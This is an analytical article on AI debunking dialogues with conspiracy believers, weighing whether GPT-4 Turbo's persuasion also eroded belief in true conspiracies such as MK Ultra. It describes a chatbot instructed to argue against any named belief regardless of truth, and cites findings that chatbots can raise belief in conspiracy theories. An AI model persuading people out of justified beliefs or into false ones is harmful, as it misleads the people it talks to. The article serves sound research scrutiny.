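# AI debunking dialogues and belief in true conspiracies

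## The experiment and what it found about true conspiracies

An AI debunking dialogue is a conversation in which a chatbot tries to talk a person out of a conspiracy theory by answering that person's own reasons for believing it. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret and malevolent work of powerful people. Many popular ones are false, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landings, but some are true. From 1953 until the early 1970s, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran MK Ultra, a secret programme of experiments in controlling human behaviour, in which it gave people LSD and other drugs without their consent and sometimes without their knowledge. In 1973 the agency's director ordered staff to destroy the files, and the American public learned the details from official inquiries later in the decade. A person who suspected these experiments in 1970 would have held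 a true conspiracy theory.

The best-known test of debunking dialogues appeared in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in *Science* in September 2024. They recruited about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had them chat with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading language models. Belief fell by about 20% among people whose chatbot argued against their theory. In a much smaller check, they found no such fall among participants whose conspiracy had really taken place. They present this result as one reason to think the chatbot was giving people largely accurate information.

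The main result surprised many psychologists. A common view in the field is that conspiracy theories satisfy psychological needs, such as certainty or control, and that believers therefore resist counterevidence. Earlier attempts to change such beliefs had achieved little. Costello and colleagues suspected a simpler reason for this: the counterevidence had been too general. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people who believe the same one may rely on quite different evidence. A language model can respond to whatever each person brings up, which is not possible with a leaflet.

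### How the experiment worked

Two studies ran online in early 2024: Study 1 in January and Study 2 in two waves, in February and March. Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and compelling, called their focal conspiracy, and then gave the evidence or events that had led them to it. Study 2 used gentler wording. Participants read a description of theories about the secret plans of individuals or groups, were told that some people call these conspiracy theories, and were asked whether they found any of them convincing.

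GPT-4 Turbo then condensed each answer into a one-sentence assertion, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The most common subjects were the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the concealment of alien life. Others included COVID-19, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Moon landings and fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. The average initial rating was above 80 in both studies.

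The researchers excluded from the analysis people who rated their own theory below 50, people who said the one-sentence summary was inaccurate, and people whose answer was not a conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo also made that last judgement, and the researchers tried three versions of the instruction for it. One version listed the Watergate cover-up and the tobacco industry's concealment of the harms of smoking as examples of statements that are *not* conspiracy theories. For the main analysis they chose a different version, which agreed best with Costello's own coding of 200 answers and let the model decide whether a documented plot counted. This step may have excluded some participants who named true conspiracies.

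Software then randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue and 40% to a conversation about a neutral topic: their experience with the American medical system, their experience with firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants then rated the same sentence again.

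In the debunking condition, the authors gave the chatbot a short instruction to persuade the user, very effectively, to stop believing the theory, and the software inserted the theory's summary into that instruction. The chatbot also received the user's belief rating, and the user's written explanation served as the opening message. The chatbot was to work from the user's own reasoning to convince them that the conspiracy lacked support, in simple language that left room for reflection and a change of mind.

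The chatbot received the same instruction for every theory, with no requirement to consider first whether the theory was true or to use only accurate arguments. So when a participant in the debunking group named MK Ultra, the chatbot's task was to argue them out of believing in it.

### The main effects

The treatment effect is the difference between the debunking group's and the neutral-topic group's belief after the conversation, adjusted for each person's initial belief. The debunking group ended 16.8 points lower in Study 1 (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points lower in Study 2 (10.07 to 14.72). In the debunking groups, belief fell by 21% of its initial level in Study 1 and 19% in Study 2, compared with 1% and 3% in the neutral-topic groups. Just over a quarter of the debunking group in Study 1 finished below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they now thought their theory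 more likely false than true.

The drop in belief lasted. When Costello and colleagues contacted the Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months, belief in the focal conspiracy had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation. Belief also fell on political subjects where people might be expected to resist persuasion, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19.

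The chatbot argued against every theory under the same instruction, so these results could not show whether people were persuaded by good evidence or by fluent argument that could have talked them out of a true belief just as easily. To find out, the authors needed participants who believed in true conspiracies, and they made three comparisons. They describe these in the article's supplement, where they write in a heading that the treatment "may be specific to false conspiracies".

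### People who named a true conspiracy

The researchers identified believers in true conspiracies among Study 2's participants after the fact, rather than recruiting them deliberately. They had GPT-4 Turbo rate each participant's focal conspiracy on a five-point scale of implausibility. Only 1.2% of participants had named one that the model placed at the "highly plausible" end. The researchers read these statements and found that all of them concerned events that had occurred.

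The true conspiracies included MK Ultra, the Gulf of Tonkin incident and ECHELON. In August 1964, the US government reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin and won authority from Congress to use force in Vietnam. The second attack almost certainly never happened. ECHELON was a surveillance network that the United States and four allies used to intercept international communications.

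The Study 2 analysis in the 2024 manuscript included 1,553 people, and 1.2% of them is about 19. With a 60/40 split, roughly 11 of those 19 would have had the debunking dialogue and 8 the neutral one.

The treatment effect for this group was +6.51 points, meaning that people whose chatbot argued against the true conspiracy ended up believing in it slightly more than people who had talked about something else. This difference was far from statistically significant (p = .76). The confidence interval ran from -39.42 to 52.45, so the data are compatible with a debunking dialogue that removes nearly 40 points of justified belief or one that adds more than 50.

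The authors also tested whether the effect for true conspiracies differed from the effect for all the others, and did find a significant difference. The gap was 20.57 points (95% confidence interval 8.00 to 33.14, p = .001), so a gap at least this large would turn up about once in a thousand times if the two effects were equal. (The supplement prints the gap with a minus sign and labels it "true minus false", but the effect for true conspiracies was the higher of the two.) The check relies mostly on this result. However, the interval for the gap is only about a quarter as wide as the interval for the true-conspiracy effect alone, although the uncertainty in that effect should carry over into the gap. The two estimates probably come from statistical models with different assumptions.

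### From plausible to implausible theories

The same ratings allowed a broader comparison that does not depend on just 19 people. If the chatbot persuades through evidence, its effect should be larger for theories that are harder to defend. Costello and colleagues report effects for three levels of plausibility.

| Focal conspiracy, as GPT-4 Turbo rated it | Share of Study 2 participants | Treatment effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
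|---|---|---|---|
| Highly plausible (1 of 5) | 1.2% | +6.51 | -39.42 to 52.45 |
| Next most plausible (2 of 5) | 5.9% | -5.47 | -14.44 to 3.60 |
| Least plausible | 30.3% | -16.28 | -21.15 to -11.41 |

The estimates fall in the expected order. The bottom row is solid because it rests on several hundred people and its interval lies far from zero. The middle row is harder to interpret. The authors describe these theories as a mixture of true statements and innocuous conspiracies, so the row is not a clean test of either kind. Its interval includes both zero and the overall 12.3-point drop in Study 2, so the chatbot could have had no effect on this group or about the same effect as on everyone else.

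GPT-4 Turbo both rated the theories and argued against them. Strictly, then, the chatbot persuaded people most on the theories that the same model rated least believable.

### Spillover to true statements

Study 1 was a different kind of test, with far more participants. Everyone rated a standard list of 15 conspiracy theories before and after the conversation, whatever their own focal conspiracy was. The list included alien spacecraft at Area 51, a royal plot to kill Princess Diana and a scheme by Coca-Cola to sell an inferior recipe on purpose. The authors treated all 15 as false, although a few are less clear-cut, such as the claim that special interest groups have suppressed cheaper or cleaner energy technologies.

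The authors included three true statements among these. One was about MK Ultra, and another was about tobacco companies hiding what they knew about the dangers of smoking. The third was about Operation Northwoods, a 1962 proposal by US military chiefs to stage attacks and blame Cuba for them, which the Kennedy administration rejected.

The dialogues were not meant to cover these statements, so any change in belief in them is spillover. The researchers measured it through discernment, a person's average belief in the true statements minus their average belief in the false ones. Discernment would rise if people became better at telling the two apart, but stay flat if they became more suspicious of all conspiracy claims, because belief in MK Ultra would fall along with belief in Area 51.

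Belief in the true conspiracies rose by 1.46 points on the 100-point scale relative to the neutral group (confidence interval -0.04 to 2.95, p = .056), just short of the usual threshold for significance. The authors suggest that the question layout may have hidden a larger effect, since people who see three true statements among mostly false ones tend to answer them all alike.

Discernment can rise even when belief in true conspiracies falls, as long as belief in false ones falls further. Other spillover results in Study 1 hint that belief in the true conspiracies did fall. Average belief in the false theories, excluding each person's focal conspiracy, fell by 3.05 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.64 in the neutral group, a difference of about 4.7 points. If discernment improved by only 1.5 points, belief in the true conspiracies would have fallen by roughly 3 points relative to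 the neutral group. This estimate is rough because the two results come from separate models and slightly different sets of items.

### The expression of concern and the corrected data

In February 2026 the article won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. Four months later the journal attached an expression of concern to it. Journals use these notices, which are not retractions, to warn readers about a possible problem while the journal looks into it.

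In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors had learned of reporting inconsistencies and of faults in the public dataset that made some of the published values hard to reproduce. They investigated and found that the manuscript and the code that produced the results had different rules for excluding participants, and that a mistake in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating that analysis when the notice appeared.

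The 2024 manuscript's abstract gives 2,190 participants, but its methods section gives 774 for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, a total of 2,327.

Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told it that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Those experiments are reassuring about the main effect, but Retraction Watch gives no details of them, and nothing in its account suggests that they covered true conspiracies.

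The authors released corrected data on 29 September 2026. *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the article's public data record, now gives screened samples of 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The fall in belief given in the summary of the findings is still about 20%. Study 1 has 26 fewer people than in the 2024 methods section. Study 2, where the authors found their believers in true conspiracies, has 207 fewer, a drop of about 13%.

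The 2024 manuscript described the main estimates as using robust standard errors, which allow some groups of people to vary more than others. The corrected analysis follows the original code and uses model-based standard errors, which assume that all groups vary equally. This choice doesn't affect the estimated effects, but it can change the width of the confidence intervals substantially when a group is very small.

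The correction also covers the true-conspiracy check. Costello and colleagues list new model results for the plausibility comparison and for discernment, along with the number of people at each level of plausibility in each condition. The effects quoted here, including the 16.8 and 12.3 points of the main result and the +6.51 for true conspiracies, are the 2024 values, and the corrected analysis may change any of them. The main effect is unlikely to change much because it rests on two thousand people. The true-conspiracy estimate rests on far fewer. If their share stayed at 1.2%, the corrected Study 2 sample would contain about 16 of them, and adding or removing two or three could change the result noticeably.

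## The case that the dialogues persuade by evidence

Those who think the debunking dialogues persuade by evidence cite the true-conspiracy check as a sign that the chatbot did not just teach people to disbelieve conspiracy theories in general. Blanket disbelief would also lower belief in false theories, so researchers who asked only about those could mistake it for good judgement. To tell the two apart, they must also ask about true conspiracies, which a person with good judgement would still believe.

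### The worry about blanket disbelief

O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan (2024), in *True discernment or blind scepticism?*, found signs of this problem in methods that psychologists already use. In two studies with 1,766 participants in total, they compared four interventions. Priming tries to put people in a more critical frame of mind before they read a theory. Inoculation gives them a weakened version of a misleading argument along with its refutation. In active inoculation, people help to work out the refutation themselves. The fourth intervention, a training method the researchers called Discernment, reminded people not to reject an idea just because someone had labelled it a conspiracy theory.

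The researchers tested participants on theories that were new to them, some plausible and some implausible. Both kinds of inoculation made people less susceptible to the implausible theories but did not help them appraise the plausible ones. Only Discernment improved their appraisal of both plausible and implausible theories.

According to University College Cork's *critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories*, O'Mahony concluded that widely used techniques "may be merely encouraging blind rejection of all conspiracy theories". The results don't quite establish that. An intervention can fail to improve people's judgement of plausible theories without making it worse, and none of the four interventions significantly changed how likely people thought hypothetical conspiracy theories were. But the studies do show that an intervention can appear effective against belief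 in implausible theories and achieve nothing on plausible ones.

The worry applies more strongly to the debunking dialogues, because the chatbot was told to argue against whatever the participant believed and did so effectively.

### What the evidence account predicts

Costello and colleagues think people are generally willing to revise their beliefs when they see compelling evidence. They write of conspiracy believers that "it just takes a genuinely strong argument to reach them". One participant who discussed the Illuminati told the chatbot that this was the first time they had received "a response that made real, logical, sense".

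If the dialogues persuade by evidence, the chatbot should struggle to argue against a true conspiracy such as MK Ultra, because it would have few facts to use if it stuck to the truth.

The 2024 results fit this prediction. The effect was smaller for more plausible theories, and belief in true conspiracies did not detectably fall. A uniform push towards disbelief would not produce this pattern.

Another analysis supports the same conclusion. The authors repeated the main comparison using only statements classified as conspiracy theories under every version of their screening instruction. This stricter rule probably removed some true conspiracies, and the effect rose by 0.4 points in Study 1 and 1.6 points in Study 2. However, these increases are small and well within the uncertainty of the original estimates.

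The evidence account also requires that the chatbot's information was accurate and that this information was what changed people's minds. Costello and his co-authors have looked for evidence of both.

### Was the chatbot's information accurate?

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to examine the chatbot's factual claims in a set of typical conversations covering all 11 main subject groups. The fact-checker rated 127 of the 128 claims true and the other misleading, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them.

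If the 128 claims were a random sample, finding no false ones would imply with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2.3% of the chatbot's claims were false. The real uncertainty is greater because the claims came from a limited set of conversations and one person rated them all.

The authors also cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo made up 2.5% of its claims when summarising text. Summarising is easier than debunking because the document supplies the facts. The chatbot in the experiment could not browse the internet, so it had to rely on its training.

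Still, the fact-check is good evidence that the chatbot rarely made false claims when it argued against common conspiracy theories. It is weaker evidence of how the chatbot would argue against belief in true conspiracies. A chatbot arguing that astronauts landed on the Moon can cite plenty of facts, so its accuracy there does not show what it would do when the facts were against it. A speaker can also mislead with true statements by leaving out important ones.

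### What the chatbot did in the conversations

The authors next asked what kinds of persuasion the chatbot had used. In ten separate runs, they had GPT-4 Turbo list the strategies it would use to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. They kept the strategies that appeared in at least half of the runs, then had the model read each conversation and rate how heavily the chatbot had used each strategy.

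By this coding, the chatbot extensively used evidence-based alternative explanations in 83% of conversations and encouraged critical thinking to a moderate or extensive degree in 99%. In most conversations it used rapport-building only moderately, and it appealed to emotion or psychological needs less.

The same model proposed the strategies, carried them out and coded the results. The authors read a small sample of conversations and saw no obvious errors, but they did not systematically check the coding against human raters. They caution that these findings "are untested and may lack validity".

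The list of strategies, which GPT-4 Turbo generated, is also limited to respectable methods, such as counterevidence, stories, empathy and Socratic questioning. It has no category for one-sided or invented evidence, so the coding can suggest that the chatbot argued from evidence but could not have revealed that the evidence was bad.

Costello and colleagues also point to how long the effect lasted as support. Psychologists distinguish persuasion through careful thought about arguments (the central route) from persuasion through superficial cues such as emotional appeals or the speaker's identity. Changes of mind through the central route tend to last longer. Belief in the focal conspiracy stayed lower for two months, which suggests that participants had seriously considered what they read. The inference is reasonable, although people can also think hard about a misleading argument and remember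 it for months.

None of this shows which part of the conversation changed people's minds. A chatbot that presents evidence is also polite, patient and articulate, and the authors acknowledge that each dialogue mixed rational argument with social cues. Researchers had to change the dialogues to separate the effects of the two.

### Taking the evidence away

In *Just the facts*, a 2025 follow-up, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the GPT-4 debunking dialogue on 1,297 people. In one version, they told participants that the AI was trying to change their minds, and in another, they asked participants to debate it. They also had the chatbot keep its answers short, or offer factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief fell in all of these versions.

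Only one version had no detectable effect, the one in which the chatbot had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. This is the best evidence that the facts are what persuade people, because the researchers removed them deliberately. The version that presented facts without otherwise trying to persuade people was still effective.

The eight versions had about 160 participants each on average. That is not many for ruling out a small effect, but it is far more than the roughly 19 people in the true-conspiracy check.

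The authors report three other findings that fit this explanation:

- Of the persuasive tactics they analysed, only those based on reasoning significantly accounted for the change in belief.
- Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly gave the chatbot's rational, evidence-focused approach as the reason.
- The effect was larger among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views.

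These findings are weaker evidence than the experimental comparison. A participant's willingness to engage, for example, could affect both the chatbot's tactics and the change in belief. People may also prefer to say that reason persuaded them, even if something else did.

*Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different possibility, that people simply accept an AI's verdict. Its two experiments involved 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. In some dialogues the AI fact-checked participants' claims and tailored its arguments to their information, and in others it used a version tailored to their values. Both kinds of dialogue reduced confidence in the claims more than simply stating that the conspiracy was incorrect, so the verdict alone did not account for the full effect. The two kinds did not differ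 significantly, which suggests that appealing to people's values added little to the fact-checking.

These experiments indicate that the chatbot needs to present evidence to persuade people, but they do not show that the evidence has to be true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots can also raise belief in conspiracy theories, though the effect was much smaller when the chatbots were told to give only accurate information.

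### Changing the messenger

The facts may have persuaded people only because an AI delivered them. People may see a chatbot as impartial, or find it less embarrassing to change their minds in front of a machine. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* with 955 participants, 506 of whom described a conspiracy theory they believed. The other 449 described another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim.

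Each participant had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which argued against their belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human style.

Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories, or about 12% of its initial level, and by 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference. Every participant had a debunking conversation, so the study has no comparison group that discussed a neutral topic. In the 2024 experiment, however, belief barely changed in such groups.

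The label was at least partly convincing. Of the participants told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote about their partner in a way that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5% against 42.7%), but the conclusion held when the researchers assumed that the conversation had no effect on anyone who dropped out.

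Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. It favoured a model without the label and writing style by more than 500,000 to one. This ratio overstates what the study shows about the label, because the fuller model had six extra terms, including several interactions, and the calculation tested them all at once. The study is good evidence against a large effect of the label, but a modest one remains possible.

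Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". If so, the AI label makes chatbots less persuasive, and the content of their messages must account for even more of the reduction in belief.

Trust in the messenger still has some influence. In the 2024 experiment, the effect was larger among people who trusted generative AI more, and among those who trusted institutions more. This is compatible with persuasion by evidence, since people who cannot easily check a fact have to decide how much to trust its source. Costello and colleagues estimate that the dialogues also reduced belief among people with minimal trust in AI, by between 6.7 and 13.6 points depending on the person's other characteristics.

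### How the authors and others present the evidence

The *Science* article reports the true-conspiracy result in its discussion of the AI's accuracy, directly after the fact-check. The authors treat it as further evidence that the chatbot's information was accurate, but this evidence is indirect. If a chatbot fails to talk someone out of believing in MK Ultra, it may have told the truth or it may have told unconvincing lies, and the change in belief doesn't show which.

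The supplement's heading, that the treatment "may be specific to false conspiracies", is closer to what the check measured. It concerns which conspiracy theories the dialogues lower belief in, and the word "may" reflects how few people the result is based on. In the article, the authors also describe the relative power of AI persuasion for true and false content as a key outstanding question, which suggests they didn't think the check had settled it.

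Some of this caution is missing from public accounts of the research. Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* quotes Rand as saying at a press briefing that the AI "overwhelmingly" gave non-conspiratorial explanations, encouraged critical thinking and provided counterevidence. This matches GPT-4 Turbo's coding, but the quote omits the researchers' warning that the coding was untested.

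The question matters more now that the chatbot is publicly available as DebunkBot. In Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, Costello recommends it as a critical thinking aid, or for when someone says "something that you think is B.S." Some claims that sound like nonsense are true, so this advice is sound only if the tool responds to the evidence rather than arguing against every claim. The university also reports that DebunkBot now runs on Google's Gemini and is "more equipped to squash conspiracy beliefs than ever". The true-conspiracy check used GPT-4 Turbo, and the Gemini version is not necessarily better at leaving true beliefs intact just because it is better at reducing conspiracy beliefs.

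## The case that the check is too weak to show this

The true-conspiracy check can support the evidence account only if its numbers can distinguish a chatbot that leaves true beliefs unchanged from one that weakens whatever belief it argues against. The doubts about the check come from the article's own figures. The outside criticism that Retraction Watch describes did not address this problem. A reader on PubPeer, a website for discussing published research, complained that the article made claims with "little information on how to assess their credibility", and others replied that the answers to many of that reader's questions were already in the article.

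### What 19 people can show

Costello and colleagues report that the debunking dialogue had no significant effect on the roughly 19 people who named a true conspiracy. A chatbot with no effect could easily have produced this result by chance, but the confidence interval for this group is wide enough to include -12.3, the average effect in Study 2. The chatbot may therefore have left belief in true conspiracies such as MK Ultra intact, or reduced it as much as it reduced belief in a typical false theory.

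Even if the AI dialogues did reduce belief in true conspiracies by 12.3 points, the researchers would nearly always have found a non-significant effect, as they did. The published interval and p-value imply a standard error of about 21 points, which is the typical distance between an estimate from a group like this and the real effect. An estimate would have to be about 45 points from zero to count as significant, so the researchers had less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a 12.3-point fall.

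Defenders of the check can point to its positive estimate, but this is only weak evidence against a fall in belief. If belief really fell by 12.3 points, an estimate of +6.5 or higher would still occur almost one time in five.

### The significant difference

If the significant 20.57-point gap between true conspiracies and all the others is sound, it largely answers the objection about size. The evidence account requires only that the effect on true beliefs be clearly weaker than the effect on false ones, not that it be exactly zero.

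The interval for the gap is suspiciously narrow, at 25 points wide against 92 for the true-conspiracy effect alone. The estimates also do not quite match. An effect of +6.5 for true conspiracies and a gap of 20.6 imply an effect of -14.1 for all other theories. But those theories made up 98.8% of Study 2, where the overall effect was -12.3, which implies about -12.5 for them. The mismatch is small, but it is another sign that the two results come from different statistical models.

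Group size gives a rough way to judge which interval is more believable, because the width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people. The interval for the whole of Study 2 extends 2.3 points either side of the estimate. The interval for a group with 1.2% of the participants should be about nine times as wide, or 21 points either side.

The rule works well for the other two groups with published results. For the second most plausible theories, it predicts an interval of 9.6 points either side, and the published interval extends 9.0. For the least plausible, it predicts 4.2, and the published interval extends 4.9. For true conspiracies, neither published interval fits the rule. The interval for the effect alone extends 46 points, more than twice the prediction. The interval for the gap extends less than 13, which would normally require more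 than 50 people.

| Basis for the uncertainty | Points either side | Interval for the gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published interval for the gap | 13 | 8 to 33 | .001 |
| Rule based on group size | 21 | -1 to 42 | about .06 |
| Published interval for the true-conspiracy effect | 46 | -25 to 67 | about .35 |

The authors report only the top row. The other two rows are calculated from their published figures, and the gap is not significant in either.

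The strength of the evidence depends heavily on which estimate of uncertainty is used. The chatbot might leave true beliefs unchanged, or it might reduce them by the same 12.3 points as other beliefs. With the published uncertainty for the gap, the data are about 75 times as likely if it leaves them unchanged as if it reduces them. With the group-size rule, they are between four and five times as likely, and with the widest interval, only about 1.5 times.

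An interval narrower than 46 points is defensible. A model fitted to everyone can use the whole sample to estimate how much answers vary, then apply that estimate to the small group. This is sensible if the answers of believers in true conspiracies vary about as much as other people's. The interval calculated from those believers alone may be so wide because one or two of them changed their ratings drastically, or because very few of them were in one of the two conditions.

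But this defence would explain a borderline result like the one in the middle row, not the result in the top row. One possible explanation for the top row is that the check used robust standard errors, as the main estimates in the 2024 manuscript did. These can be too small when a group has only a few members.

Phelan reports that Costello and colleagues say their corrected results match the originals, but that assurance covers the article as a whole and does not single out this comparison. The participant counts in their corrected data will at least show whether the conditions were very unequal in size.

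### What the spillover figures imply

Study 1 avoids the problem of tiny numbers, but its spillover results raise a different doubt. Relative to the neutral group, belief in the false statements fell by 4.69 points while discernment rose by 1.46, which implies that belief in the true statements fell by about 3.2 points, or about two-thirds as much. Even if discernment rose by 2.95 points, the top of its confidence interval, belief in the true statements would still have fallen by about 1.7 points.

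This estimate is rough, partly because the figure for false statements leaves out any that matched a participant's focal conspiracy, while the description of discernment mentions no such exclusion. On average, 0.7 of the 15 statements matched a person's focal conspiracy, and belief in those statements fell by about 12 points, so including them would make the implied fall slightly larger, about 3.6 points. A direct estimate would be better, and could be made from the corrected data record, which counts answers to true and false statements separately.

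The paper's point about the question layout offers a partial defence, because someone who lowered every rating a little may have lowered their rating of MK Ultra out of habit, without doubting that it happened. But in that case the list is also poor evidence that the dialogues improve discernment.

The discernment measure also counted the statement about suppressed energy technologies as false. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (including Costello, Pennycook and Rand), used exactly the same sentence but classed it as a true conspiracy. If belief in it fell as much as belief in the average false statement, counting it as true would cut the gain in discernment from about 1.5 points to 1.1.

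Rabb and colleagues also collected data that could support a better test. Participants rated a list of conspiracies that included true ones, then rated the whole list again about a month after a debunking dialogue or one of two comparison conditions. Of the 1,224 participants, 896 returned. The main analyses concern antisemitic beliefs and attitudes towards Jews, but the same ratings could show whether belief in MK Ultra fell too.

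A small fall in belief in true conspiracies would not refute the evidence account. Someone who has just learned that one theory rests on bad evidence has some reason to be more careful about others they know only by hearsay. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports suggestive evidence of such caution. People whose AI dialogue had debunked theories about the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump were later less receptive to conspiracy thinking about the second. This caution helps when the next theory is false, but it also makes people slower to believe a true one.

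### How the researchers found the true conspiracies

Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to a debunking or a neutral conversation, but participants chose their own theories, so whether a theory was true or false was not randomized. Someone who names the Gulf of Tonkin may know more history, or trust institutions less, than someone who names the Moon landings. The debunking effect was smaller among people with little trust in institutions, whatever they believed. A weaker effect on true conspiracies could therefore be due to differences in who names them, rather than to the conspiracies being true.

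The researchers looked for true conspiracies only among the theories that GPT-4 Turbo had rated highly plausible. When they compared true conspiracies with the rest, they therefore counted the true statements rated one level less plausible as part of the rest.

Any true theory that the model wrongly classified as far-fetched would also have ended up among the rest. A debunking chatbot could do the most damage with such a theory, because it would have plenty of official denials to cite and little sign that they were wrong. A model trained on the published sources of 1970 might well have classified MK Ultra as far-fetched. The 2024 check covers only conspiracies that had become common knowledge by the time OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo.

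The screening for genuine conspiracy theories may have removed more examples of true conspiracies. In Study 2, the researchers excluded 514 people for not supplying a genuine conspiracy theory. Many of them presumably said they believed none. But if 19 of them, fewer than 4%, had named a documented plot, keeping them would have doubled the true-conspiracy group.

Later uses of the screen suggest that it can remove a large share of participants. The latest version of *Just the facts* reports two studies, the second of which used a newer model and a more inclusive instruction. The screen removed 1,828 people in the first study, about 55% of those who reached it, and 296 in the second, about 20%. The studies also differed in other ways, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop.

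*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) found that, on the public DebunkBot website, the AI judged that 44% of people who wrote at least 30 characters had not described a conspiracy theory. Two-thirds of that 44% continued with the debunking version anyway. Some of those conversations may have been about documented plots, but the website has no neutral-topic group for comparison.

The authors can point out that their screen agreed well with Costello's judgement, scoring .80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the model applied roughly the standard Costello had in mind, but not that documented plots passed the screen, since a person and a model can agree that Watergate is not a conspiracy theory. A better defence is that the screen used only what people wrote before their conversations, so it could not create a false effect among those who remained. It could only limit the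 number and kind of true conspiracies in the sample. The authors have also published the conversations of participants they excluded, so other researchers can look for documented plots among them.

Defenders of the check can also point to the broader pattern across plausibility levels, which does not depend on the 19 people. The effect for the least plausible theories, named by about 470 people, differs by 10.8 points from the effect for the second most plausible level, named by about 90. Combining their published intervals gives a range of roughly 0.6 to 21 points for this difference, which just excludes zero. The theories without separately published results account for about 63% of participants. For the overall effect to be -12.3, their average effect must have been about -11.4, which lies between the effects for the other two groups.

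This pattern is better evidence than the true-conspiracy comparison, and it suggests the chatbot probably didn't push people towards disbelief equally on every theory. But GPT-4 Turbo judged how plausible the theories were, and people chose the theories themselves. A chatbot that was less persuasive against any plausible theory, true or false, would produce the same pattern. The chatbot may also have reduced some justified belief, since the best estimate at the second most plausible level, which included true statements, is still a fall of 5.5 points.

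## Whether the safeguard lies in the listener or the chatbot

Even a check with thousands of participants would not show why belief in true conspiracies survived. GPT-4 Turbo may have argued that MK Ultra never happened and failed to persuade people, or it may have told them that the CIA experiments were real. In the first case, people's ability to resist bad arguments gives them some protection against any chatbot, including one built to deceive them. In the second, their protection depends on which model they talk to and what its operator tells it to do.

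### What the chatbot said about true conspiracies

Press reports disagree on whether the safeguard lies in the listener or the chatbot. According to Popular Science, when participants named a true conspiracy, such as the tobacco industry's or MK Ultra, the AI "actually validated the beliefs" and gave them more evidence. *Why AI is better than humans* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that the bot was "unable to talk people out of" true beliefs, and that some people came to believe them more strongly. This wording could also mean that the chatbot tried to change those beliefs and failed.

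Two statements fit the first version better. Rand told the Los Angeles Times, "It was essentially following facts." Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello now works, says DebunkBot explains why a theory is improbable or untrue, "Unless, of course, the claim is provably true."

None of these accounts quotes a conversation about a true conspiracy, and the *Science* article gives only the change in belief. But Costello and colleagues have put all the conversations online. Fewer than 20 people discussed a true conspiracy with the debunking chatbot, so a reader could go through those dialogues in an afternoon and count how often the chatbot confirmed the conspiracy, hedged or argued against it. Without such a count, the press reports are the best evidence available, and they suggest that the chatbot confirmed at least some true conspiracies.

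If GPT-4 Turbo confirmed the true conspiracies that people named, the check did not test their resistance to bad arguments. Even a very gullible person who named MK Ultra would have kept believing in it after reading that it was real. The result would still reflect well on GPT-4 Turbo, which gave accurate information despite being instructed to argue the other way. But it would show very little about how people would respond if a chatbot argued skilfully that MK Ultra was a myth.

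### When the truth is disputed

A chatbot can confirm MK Ultra because official inquiries documented it. It has no such record to rely on when the facts are in dispute. US intelligence agencies, for example, have reached different conclusions about whether the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan.

Dollman, who analysed the data from the public DebunkBot website, tried the lab-leak hypothesis on it. As in the 2024 study, the chatbot had to argue against whatever a visitor entered, and its instruction called the entry an "epistemically fraught belief". When Dollman mentioned how close the Wuhan Institute of Virology was to the first outbreak, the chatbot agreed that it was natural to question such coincidences, then argued against a leak. Dollman found its answers long, general and a little evasive. It made its most convincing point only when Dollman asked for the single piece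 of evidence most damaging to the hypothesis.

In a second conversation, Dollman suggested that ketogenic diets have health benefits beyond cutting calories and gave this a 55% chance of being true. The chatbot "seemed forced to argue" as though the claim were absurd and Dollman were certain of it.

Two conversations are too few to measure how often this happens, but they show how the tool can go wrong. The instruction only makes sense if the user believes too much. If the user's confidence is already reasonable, a successful dialogue makes it less reasonable.

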